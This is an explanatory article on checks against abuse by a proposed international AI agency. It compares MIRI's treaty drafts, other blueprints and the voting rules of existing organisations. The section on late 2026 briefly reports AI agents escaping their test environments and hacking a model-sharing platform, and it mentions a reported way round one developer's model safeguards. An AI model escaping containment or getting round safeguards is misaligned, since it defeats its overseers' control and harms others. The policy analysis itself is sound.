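# Institutional checks against abuse by an international AI agency

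## What an international AI agency would do and how it could abuse its powers

An international AI agency is a proposed treaty-based organisation that would set limits on AI development or check that states keep to limits they have agreed. Its advocates compare it with the agencies that inspect nuclear plants and chemical factories, and they want it because a dangerous AI system built in one country could harm all the others. However, people who otherwise support the idea worry about the agency's powers. An organisation that can enter data centres, read companies' training code and order work to stop could also favour some states over others, leak what it learns or act on bad evidence, and the states that created it might find it hard to correct. Treaties can include safeguards against this, such as voting thresholds, courts and expiry dates, and existing international organisations have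 tried most of them.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, from panels that assess the science to schemes that distribute the benefits of AI. Checks against abuse matter most for the model that the review labelled "enforcement of standards or restrictions". A scientific panel could mislead its readers, but an enforcement body could also have the power to shut down AI projects.

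### The proposed powers

In September 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed example of the enforcement model, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is a research group that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Its draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration, so the powers they thought necessary matter more than the wording.

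The agency's central power is control of the compute thresholds, which limit the computation used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the thresholds use computation as a measurable stand-in. Under the ISIA draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be left alone. The agency would supervise everything in between, and it could also move the limits.

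Before a run in the supervised band begins, the state must report it, hand over all the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency may refuse the run if it considers that access insufficient. If it does not reply within 30 days, the run counts as approved. But the agency can extend this period as often as it likes, and a state that objects to the delay can appeal only to the agency's own head or board. MIRI's commentary describes the band as one of "reporting but not approval", which is hard to reconcile with the agency's power to refuse runs.

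Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared to the agency. States must file a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The agency may also carry out a challenge inspection, visiting a suspected site at short notice at another state's request. The limits on hardware and on training support each other. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer who stayed below the inspection limit could make only slow progress in secret.

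If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. The clause sets no time limit and does not specify which part of the agency gives the order. The agency can also find that a state has violated the treaty. Under the draft, other states could then respond with "protective actions", which as a last resort could include destroying that state's chips.

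### The assembly, the board and the secretariat

Most international agencies with technical duties have three organs, and MIRI copied them from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The assembly includes all the state parties (the states that have joined the treaty). The board, a small group of states, makes the main decisions between the assembly's meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under a Director-General.

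The agency gets its power from the states, which accept the treaty's limits when they join. In the ISIA draft, each state has one vote in the assembly, which meets at least once a year. The assembly sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the board's fifteen members. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The board approves challenge inspections, and it appoints and can recall the Director-General, who runs the staff and proposes changes to the technical rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later draft, the coalition draft, describes a much shorter chain of authority, in which a council that at first consists of the United States and China decides by unanimity and appoints the head of a technical body.

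Each step moves power further from the states that gave it. The inspectors see the data centre, the Director-General sees the inspectors' reports, and the board sees what the Director-General sends it. The board may therefore be in a weak position to question its staff, even with full legal authority over them. MIRI's paper acknowledges that governments may also hesitate to give technical experts so much power, or may suspect that the most powerful members will control the agency, while the experts may doubt that diplomats can settle technical questions fast enough. States could avoid part of the problem by inspecting each other instead of creating an agency, as Washington and Moscow did under nuclear arms treaties such as the START agreements.

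### Five kinds of abuse

Abuse here means using a power that the treaty does not grant, or using a granted power for a purpose outside the treaty. The abuser may be an inspector, the Director-General or a group of states that controls the board.

*Selective enforcement* means applying a rule unevenly, even if the rule itself is sound. For instance, an agency might approve one board member's training runs within a week but keep extending its review of a rival's near-identical runs for months. The ISIA draft allows unlimited extensions, which would make this easy to do and hard to prove, because each extension looks like caution when taken alone.

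An agency *acts beyond its mandate* when it regulates matters that states never gave it authority over. For example, an agency that oversees the training of very large models might begin ordering governments to withdraw small chatbots because its board dislikes their political answers. The ISIA draft leaves some room for this, because the agency's own activities may "elaborate" the list of dangerous AI activities. This flexibility is useful because developers keep finding new methods, but it lets the agency help define the limits of its own authority.

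*Misuse of confidential information* could be commercial, as when an inspector passes a company's training code to a competitor abroad, or military. A MIRI paper notes that Iran kept its working centrifuges at two designated sites under its 2015 nuclear agreement, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The paper counts this in favour of gathering chips in a few places, since other states could strike a violator more easily. A government deciding whether to file a register of every large chip cluster on its territory may conclude that doing so would make the clusters easier to attack.

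An agency may also *act on false or manipulated evidence*, whether its officials are deceived or complicit. It might, for example, halt a laboratory's training run based on chip records that a rival state's intelligence service had doctored. International staff depend on what governments tell them, and the ISIA would collect secret intelligence from its members. A national case from June 2026 suggests the kind of dispute that could follow. The US government directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order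 and how anyone could review it.

*Evading scrutiny* means keeping others from examining a decision. A Director-General might classify the reasons for a pause order so that neither the affected company nor the other member states can read them. This abuse is difficult to recognise because some secrecy is legitimate. For example, the ISIA would share nothing about a declared training run unless it found a violation. That rule protects companies, but it would also prevent a state that suspected favouritism from comparing the runs the agency condemned with those it allowed.

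### The two errors

A check on an agency can fail by allowing an improper decision or by blocking a needed one. Almost any check that makes one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely. For example, if a pause order needs the consent of every board member, a hostile majority cannot use it against a rival, but a state with a reckless laboratory can veto an order to stop that laboratory.

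A little arithmetic shows what the trade depends on. Let *q* be the share of proposed orders that are improper. Suppose that a stricter check stops an additional fraction *a* of the improper orders and, as a side effect, an additional fraction *b* of the proper ones. If an improper order does damage *I* and the loss of a needed order does damage *N*, the stricter check is worth having when

*q* × *a* × *I* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *N*.

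In a hypothetical example, one order in ten is improper, and the stricter check blocks an additional 30 per cent of improper orders and an additional 10 per cent of proper ones. The left side is then 0.03 × *I* and the right side is 0.09 × *N*, so the check is worthwhile only if an improper order does more than three times as much damage as blocking a proper one.

Much of the disagreement about an AI agency is over the values of *I* and *N*. MIRI researchers compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and anyone who agrees with them will put *N* so high that few checks on a pause order seem worth the delay. Someone who thinks that danger is remote, or who expects a great power to capture the agency, will conclude from the same formula that many checks are worth the delay. Nobody can estimate *q* for an organisation that does not exist. It would probably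 also vary with the checks, since officials who expect a court or a board to examine their orders have a reason not to propose bad ones.

Treaty writers also choose which error to risk when they decide what happens if nobody acts. Under the ISIA draft, a training run can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond, so a run that should have been refused may proceed. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the board approves it. An unjustified restriction could therefore last a month, and a justified one could lapse because the board failed to agree.

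### Four existing organisations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Its board can find that a state has broken its inspection agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. These agreements bind the states that have concluded them, and IAEA inspectors cannot close a plant. The IAEA is the closest comparison for an AI agency's inspections. Accascina, a former UN development official, also sees a political similarity, since in 1953 nuclear capability also lay mainly with two rival powers and an agency looked impossible. The comparison is weaker for approvals, because the IAEA mostly checks accounts of a physical material that changes little from one decade to the next, whereas an AI agency would judge planned work in advance, against limits that might need revision every few months.

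The *World Trade Organization* (WTO) administers trade agreements among its member governments, which make decisions by consensus. When one member complains about another, a panel rules on the dispute, and a government that ignores a final ruling may face authorised trade retaliation. WTO rules bind governments, not companies. The organization is a poor model for data-centre inspection because it has no inspectors and issues no stop orders. It is more useful for thinking about voting and courts, because its consensus rule let the United States block appointments to its appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases.

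The *European Union* (EU) makes laws that bind its 27 member states and, in many fields, companies directly. Its executive, the European Commission, can investigate and fine companies, which can ask the EU's courts to annul its decisions. Of the four bodies, the EU is the closest to an agency that gives orders to AI developers and can be challenged in court over those orders. But its member states have a common market, an elected parliament and decades of shared law, and there is little reason to expect the United States and China to accept a similar arrangement.

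The *UN Security Council* decides on threats to international peace. It has fifteen members, and each of the five permanent members can veto substantive decisions. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member, including those that voted against them or had no vote. An AI agency that could not coerce states itself might refer findings of non-compliance to the Council, as the IAEA can. The Council is a poor model for routine supervision because it is a political body with no technical inspectorate. MIRI borrowed the Council's permanent seats for the ISIA board but gave every board member one equal vote and no veto.

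### Where things stand in late 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for talks among states (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). China's World AI Cooperation Organization followed in July 2026, with 29 signatory countries according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills 2026). The same month, Accascina observed that no multilateral body had technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States do test leading models, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

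Pressure for something stronger grew after July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI, an American developer, escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI systems cross certain levels of capability, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A News reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. At the launch 22 leaders had endorsed the call, but the United States and China had not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The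 call does not create an agency or set any threshold.

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told it that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. This objection is a greater obstacle than any drafting detail, because the United States hosts many of the leading laboratories and an agency without it could inspect few of the most important sites.

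The November texts are more cautious than the September call. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies promised common evaluation methods and said they would share reports on serious incidents. They left oversight with national authorities and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026 and the next Global Dialogue for May 2027.

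## The published draft treaties and agency blueprints

Most of the detailed plans for an international AI agency come from researchers, and governments have not adopted any of them. The plans differ most in the agency's purpose, which affects the kind of abuse to expect. Some would use the agency to stop AI development above a fixed limit, others would let development continue under common rules, and one would have a group of governments build the most advanced AI themselves. An agency that can only forbid things might forbid them unfairly, but one that builds AI would also own a technology that its members fear any single country might monopolise.

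### Plans to halt development

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would halt the largest training runs without first creating an agency. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit human-level AI. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. States would then negotiate in good faith to create an agency that verified compliance, adjusted both limits and studied how to control very powerful AI. In the meantime, they would declare their large concentrations of chips, meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, and report suspected developers of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council.

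This order of events might make the treaty quicker to agree, but governments would accept the limits before they knew who could change them. The future agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that human-level AI could be built safely, and much of that evidence would come from its own research. Miotti's text has no board, no voting rule and no procedure for challenging the agency's judgement.

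MIRI's ISIA draft sets out a design for the missing agency. The ISIA would supervise training runs, inspect chip clusters and monitor the factories that make AI chips. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. In data centres, the agency could station inspectors, install cameras and limit how fast chips run or exchange data. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify.

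The agency's broadest power would be over research. The restricted category covers work that would make frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, research into AI methods other than machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. The agency's Research Controls division would sort this work into controlled research, which states must monitor, and banned research, which states must prevent and may not fund, teach or publish. The division could interview scientists, track where they live and work, and place auditors inside organisations. It could also propose changes to the categories' boundaries.

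*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI paper, argues that a limit on computation is not enough. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued for five years, a developer would need about one 240th of the original amount, and ordinary home computers might eventually be enough.

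If the ISIA's board found that a state had broken the treaty, it could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. A state accused by another would have five days to explain itself, and the board would hear the dispute if the explanation did not settle it. The treaty would have no end date, but its members would hold a review conference every three years, and any of them could leave on 12 months' notice. One negative vote would be enough to defeat an amendment.

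### From fifteen members to two

Two months after the ISIA draft, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the coalition draft. It has the same main thresholds and similar chip controls and research bans, but a very different group of states makes the decisions. It has no assembly, and a Coalition Technical Body replaces the secretariat. The United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council, set policy and adopt the budget. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. The council may invite other states to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

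Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this arrangement, the first of which is power. The United States and China have most of the companies at the frontier of AI development, so no agreement could work without both. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, another might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every state to join eventually, and they expect the United States and China to be able to bring the others in through incentives or, if necessary, sanctions.

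The paper also argues that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve a change. The technical body could respond quickly as AI methods changed, subject to a veto. Elsewhere, the paper argues that the need for consensus would protect the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. Both claims can be true, but in different circumstances. The two governments could change the rules quickly when relations between Washington and Beijing were good, but a disagreement between them would block any change.

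Another reason is that neither government is likely to trust an international staff to tell it whether the other is cheating. The coalition draft lets each run its own verification programme with its own intelligence services, and requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. The draft's rationale is that this would give each side the assurance it needs while reducing its independence as little as possible.

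These arguments favor a small council, but none shows that a board of fifteen would have failed. A likely reason for the change is that neither country would accept a board on which it held one vote in fifteen. Scher and colleagues nearly say this when they write that powerful states will join only if an agreement suits their security and economic interests. They leave room for other influential countries to negotiate a seat. MIRI's 2026 summary is less encouraging, and describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China.

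The states outside the council lose several protections that they had in the ISIA draft:

- If the ISIA finds that a declared training run broke the rules, it must give every member enough information to judge the finding for itself. The coalition's technical body shares its information on declared runs with the United States and China.
- The ISIA's board must report to the assembly on each use of protective actions. The coalition's council also reviews them, but there is no assembly to receive a report.
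- Any member of the ISIA can block an amendment. In the coalition, the council's consensus is enough to change the obligations of every member. The authors' commentary describes major revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article itself does not require this.

Training runs are also no longer approved by default when the agency doesn't respond. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the consent of two foreign governments. This guards better against dangerous runs, but it also gives two states a veto over other countries' training runs.

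Some of the changes protect those under inspection. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. A researcher's home state may observe interviews to prevent misconduct. The new draft also drops the earlier plan to monitor researchers' whereabouts, although it would still track their employment. Most of these safeguards limit what an inspector can do at a particular site and do little to limit the council.

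The authors acknowledge that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government could misuse the concentration of AI hardware in a few places, the monitoring of training runs or the tracking of researchers. They judge this risk smaller than that of the current course, on which they argue a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government partners. Between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give societies time to prepare institutions to govern it.

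That comparison depends on whether those few people could control what they had built. MIRI's main argument for a halt is that nobody yet knows how to align such a system, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. A superintelligence that escaped control would be a catastrophe, but it would not make its developers dictators. The worst authoritarian outcome of the current course therefore requires alignment to go better than MIRI expects. Scher and colleagues also warn that less capable AI could strengthen police states through surveillance and propaganda, a danger that does not depend on controlling a superintelligence. But the coalition draft would leave much of today's AI in use.

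They suggest that narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency would reduce the risk of governments abusing new powers over their own citizens. This leaves open how a third country could protect itself if the two council members agreed to use the rules against it, for instance by approving each other's training runs and refusing everyone else's.

### Plans to regulate development

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that states and companies followed them, and help more countries share in the benefits of AI, without stopping AI development. Belfield took this combination of duties from the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. The paper addresses several objections to the comparison, including that software is harder to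 inspect than uranium. Belfield answers that a large training run needs a very large and expensive data centre, which inspectors can find.

The agency would acquire its powers gradually. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share their methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then start to monitor compliance, at first remotely and later through trial inspections of data centres. This gradual approach is a safeguard because governments could see how the agency handled small powers before they gave it larger ones, but it is slow. Belfield expected the institutes to test a new generation of models during 2025, and late in 2026 international inspections had still not begun.

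Under Belfield's proposal, a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state whose regulations the agency had not certified. The penalty could be severe because few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three suppliers, while each type of equipment on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The arrangement separates inspection from enforcement, but the countries that control the chip supply would have the most influence over the penalty because the proposal builds on existing export controls.

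The plan also assumes that better AI will continue to need more computation. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many small sites. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have a more basic objection to regulation of this kind. They argue that nobody knows how to align very advanced AI, and that an international standards body would not know either.

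*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a structure that could include both regulation and a ban. States would first agree on a broad convention on shared aims, then add separate protocols on particular problems, beginning with AI safety. With this method, also used in climate treaties, disagreement on one subject need not delay agreement on another.

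The safety protocol could create five bodies. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. There would also be a joint research laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. The treatment of an AI system would depend on its assessed risk:

- Systems with a negligible global risk would need no international rules.
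- Systems with a manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Only the joint laboratory could develop and run systems with a higher but still tolerable risk.
- Nobody could develop systems with an unacceptable risk until better safety measures were available.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to decide how much risk the world should tolerate and scientists to estimate how much risk a particular system poses. For comparison, they note that regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. Keeping the two questions apart would make it harder for a council to present a political preference as a technical finding. The separation would be weakest around the joint laboratory, because any decision to move a system from the licensed class to the next one would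 transfer the work from companies to a laboratory set up under the same protocol.

### A plan to build AI jointly

*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organisation Forethought, goes further and puts the most powerful AI in the hands of the international body itself. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

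"Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the results. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's drafts, partly because Forethought wants AGI development to continue under joint control.

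The project would also have power over countries that did not join. It would decide whether each was "in good standing", based partly on whether the country had trained a model above the limit without the project's permission. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the project's AI. The rest would be cut off from AI-related trade.

The draft treaty gives more detail on voting than on institutions, and it does not describe a board or a permanent inspectorate. Countries would vote in proportion to their investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win an ordinary vote alone, but a list of major decisions would need two thirds. These include when to release a model, how to enforce the agreement and what principles the AI should follow, such as not being loyal to any single country or person.

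Other safeguards would be physical. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. A government that suspected abuse could use its switch without winning a vote or waiting for a court. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founding members. The author suspects that the United States might refuse this constraint, and suggests a milder version in which each founding member could own some of the chips and destroy only those.

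Forethought's main argument is that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on safeguards. The author adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less of a risk than one leader chosen at random. But the argument holds only if the other members have real influence, and the note says that other countries could persuade Washington to join partly because the United States would still control "the vast majority of what happens". A project that restrains its largest member less is easier to create but offers less protection against that member. The author is tentative about the whole idea and lists concentration of power among the main worries.

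### The safeguards compared

The World AI Cooperation Organization is further along than any of these plans, because governments have already signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. But its voting, dispute and exit rules remain unclear, so it is too early to treat the organisation as evidence for or against any particular safeguard.

The table compares the six research proposals. "Yes" means that the plan's text includes the device, and "no" means that it does not. "Unclear" means that the text does not clearly support either answer, often because the plan is only an outline. A separate enforcer is a body outside the agency that decides on the penalty after the agency reports a violation. The entries for Intelsat for AGI refer to the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note.

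| Plan | Supermajority | Separate enforcer | Limit on emergency orders | Outside review | Expiry | Exit | Publication duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
| ISIA draft | Yes | No | Yes, but not for pauses | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coalition draft | Yes, by consensus | No | Yes, but not for pauses | No | No | Yes | No |
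| IAEA for AI | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI safety protocol | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The table makes the plans look more alike than they are. For example, the ISIA draft requires two thirds of the board to approve a few decisions, such as appointing the Director-General, while the coalition draft requires both council members to agree on every council action. Both MIRI drafts limit emergency orders through the 30-day rule for urgent changes to the thresholds, which does not cover pause orders.

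Almost every plan lacks outside review and a duty to publish, and none clearly has either. The dispute mechanism proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues might become a form of outside review if it could overturn the agency's own orders, rather than only settle disagreements between governments. In MIRI's drafts, a state that objects to a council decision can appeal only to the council itself, and a company has no right of appeal.

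Expiry dates and separate enforcers are nearly as rare. Belfield proposes a separate enforcer. Forethought's treaty is an interim arrangement that states must replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. MIRI left out an expiry date because Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and governments have strong controls on misuse, which they think could take decades.

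The oddest gap is that the Director-General in both MIRI drafts never has to release detailed information, but may do so if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A state that takes protective action, such as destroying another country's data centre, must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, whereas the agency could order the same data centre to pause its work without publishing anything.

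## Who sits on the board and how votes are weighted

Drafters who give a board the power to stop a training run must decide which states sit on it and how much each vote counts. They can reserve permanent seats for named states, have the assembly elect members, or mix the two. They can also set seats aside for the most technically advanced states, or divide seats among regions, as the International Telecommunication Union does for its 48-member council. According to ITU's *Council Member States*, Africa has 13 seats, Asia and Australasia 13, the Americas 9, Western Europe 8, and Eastern Europe and northern Asia 5.

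On most boards each state has one vote, but some organisations give more votes to members that pay more or use a service more. A treaty can also require a double majority, in which a proposal must win two separate counts. The EU's Council, for example, counts both member states and their populations. Permanent seats and weighted votes mainly protect powerful states, which might otherwise stay outside the agency. Regional quotas and equal votes protect the other members from those powerful states.

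### How the IAEA fills its board

The IAEA's board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates 13 of them, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology and then adding the leading state from any of eight world regions that would otherwise have no such member. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Regional quotas cover 20 of the elected seats, from five for Latin America to one for the Far East, and the other two are shared among African and Asian groups. The conference elects half of the 22 each year, and IAEA (2025) announced the latest 11 that September. Elected members must step down after their term, but the outgoing board can designate the same advanced states every year.

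*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to trace the reasons for this mixture to 1955 and 1956. A draft that the United States circulated in 1955 gave ten of 16 seats to the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. Belgium, then a major producer of that material, argued that there would be no agency without the producers. India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation". Twelve governments settled on 23 seats, 13 designated and 10 elected. The agency needed the states that had the material and expertise, but many other states would not accept an agency run by those states alone. The founders of an AI agency would have a similar problem with the United States and China.

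A region's most technically advanced state could not always speak for the region. In 1957 the designated seat for Africa and the Middle East on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board went to South Africa, the most advanced nuclear state there. South Africa still had a designated seat in 1973, although the African states kept its apartheid government out of their regional group.

Informal promises also failed to secure seats. A South African delegate told the board in 1961 that negotiators had privately agreed to give Africa and the Middle East one of the three seats not assigned to any region. Morocco stood for the seat in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment reserving three seats for the region but passed over an African candidate at the same session. Ghana and Tunisia then attended board meetings as non-voting observers. The region got its guaranteed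 seats when the amendment took effect in 1963.

Since then, the board has been very hard to change. It had seats for 38 per cent of members in 1957 and has seats for about 19 per cent now. In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase to 43 seats, but two thirds of members must accept the change, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Members must also approve a list that assigns every state to a region, which they have never done, partly because Arab states objected to placing Israel in the Middle East group before a regional peace settlement. However, when China joined in 1984, the board agreed without discussion to create a designated seat for it.

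Mayhew also describes attempts to find a fairer formula. In 1988, a working group compared six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear research capability and financial contributions, and wrote of "the futility of adopting any single factor". Another group in the 1990s found fair support for a list of technical criteria but could not agree on how much each should count. An AI agency that ranked states by technical ability would face the same argument over how much weight to give chips, models and researchers.

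### Weighted votes and separate counts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. A formula based on national income, trade and financial flows, and reserves guides each member's quota, which determines most of its votes. About 5 per cent of the votes are divided equally among members. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the IMF needs 85 per cent of the votes to amend its rules or change the quotas. The United States is the only member with more than 15 per cent, so it is the only one that can block these decisions by itself. Because the rule covers quotas, other members cannot reduce the American share below the blocking level without American consent.

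Large IMF members appoint or elect their own director on the executive board, while smaller members form groups that share one. At the World Bank, which has a similar structure, a director cannot split the group's votes. A small country that disagrees with its director may therefore have its votes cast for a position it opposes. Formal votes are rare in both organisations, but a member that could win a vote has more influence over a compromise.

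Choosing a suitable weight is harder for an AI agency. Weights based on computing power would give the most votes to the states the agency had the most reason to inspect. Weights based on population would leave the Netherlands, whose equipment is essential for making advanced chips, with almost no influence.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in the deep ocean beyond national waters, protects powerful members without weighting their votes. Its 36-member council reserves seats for large consumers, investors and exporters of the minerals, as well as for developing countries and the regions. In the election for 2027 to 2030, International Seabed Authority (2026) lists Italy and Russia among the consumers, and France, Germany and South Korea among the investors. A proposal with two thirds of the votes still fails if most members of any one chamber, or voting group, such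 as the investors, oppose it. The regional quotas add up to 37 seats, so the regions take turns giving one up (International Seabed Authority, 2023).

Great powers sometimes accept weighted votes. The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to ITER, a fusion research project in which the EU has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has much more than 10 per cent. Britain and China both belong to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where Britain has about 3 per cent of the votes. Forethought suspects that governments may accept such arrangements only in organisations that lend money or depend on large contributions. An inspection agency would do neither, although a joint project to build AI would need large contributions.

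### Seats and votes in the AI drafts

The ISIA board would consist of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten members from different regions, elected for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, so eight of the 15 votes would make a majority of the full board. The permanent members could win with the support of three elected members, but the ten elected members could outvote all five of them. The United States and China would have only two votes between them, so they could easily lose.

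This choice of permanent members reflects the postwar settlement of 1945 more than today's AI industry. The ISIA would monitor chip factories, yet it would reserve no seats for the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The IAEA's method might seat them, and it would let the outgoing board revise the list each year. But current members would then help decide which countries counted as advanced.

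The coalition draft avoids these problems by starting with only two members, each with a veto. Forethought's joint project has weighted votes instead, based on each member's investment. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the shares are:

| Group | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% |
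| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies without votes | 23% |

If every share carried votes, the United States would have 52 per cent and the other shareholders 48 per cent, so the others could not pass anything the United States opposed. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from them.

The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so if no one else voted with the United States, practically all of them would have to agree. But the United States could instead get the 14.7 points it needs from later buyers and ignore the other founders. The main proposal prevents this with a double majority, which also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five of the other eight. Any four founders could block the decision,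 even though four of the other eight would hold only 7.5 per cent of the votes if their shares were equal.

The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this second count. Under that text, opponents would need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision, which the other eight founders could not reach alone. The text also leaves open how to count shares that carry no vote. The project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages, partly to companies. If no government had bought any of it and only the remaining votes counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make major decisions alone.

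Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. If the founders divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably have no seat, despite being a founder. Forethought concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but argues that the United States might not accept a plan less favourable to itself.

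Intelsat, the plan's model, had a similar weakness. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members' votes depended on how much they used the satellite system, and an American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years. Under the early agreements, the United States needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote beyond its own to make an important decision, so it needed some European support. After 60 days of disagreement it needed only 8.5, which it could get without Europe. Small changes in a weighting can therefore decide whether a group of allies can block a decision or only delay it.

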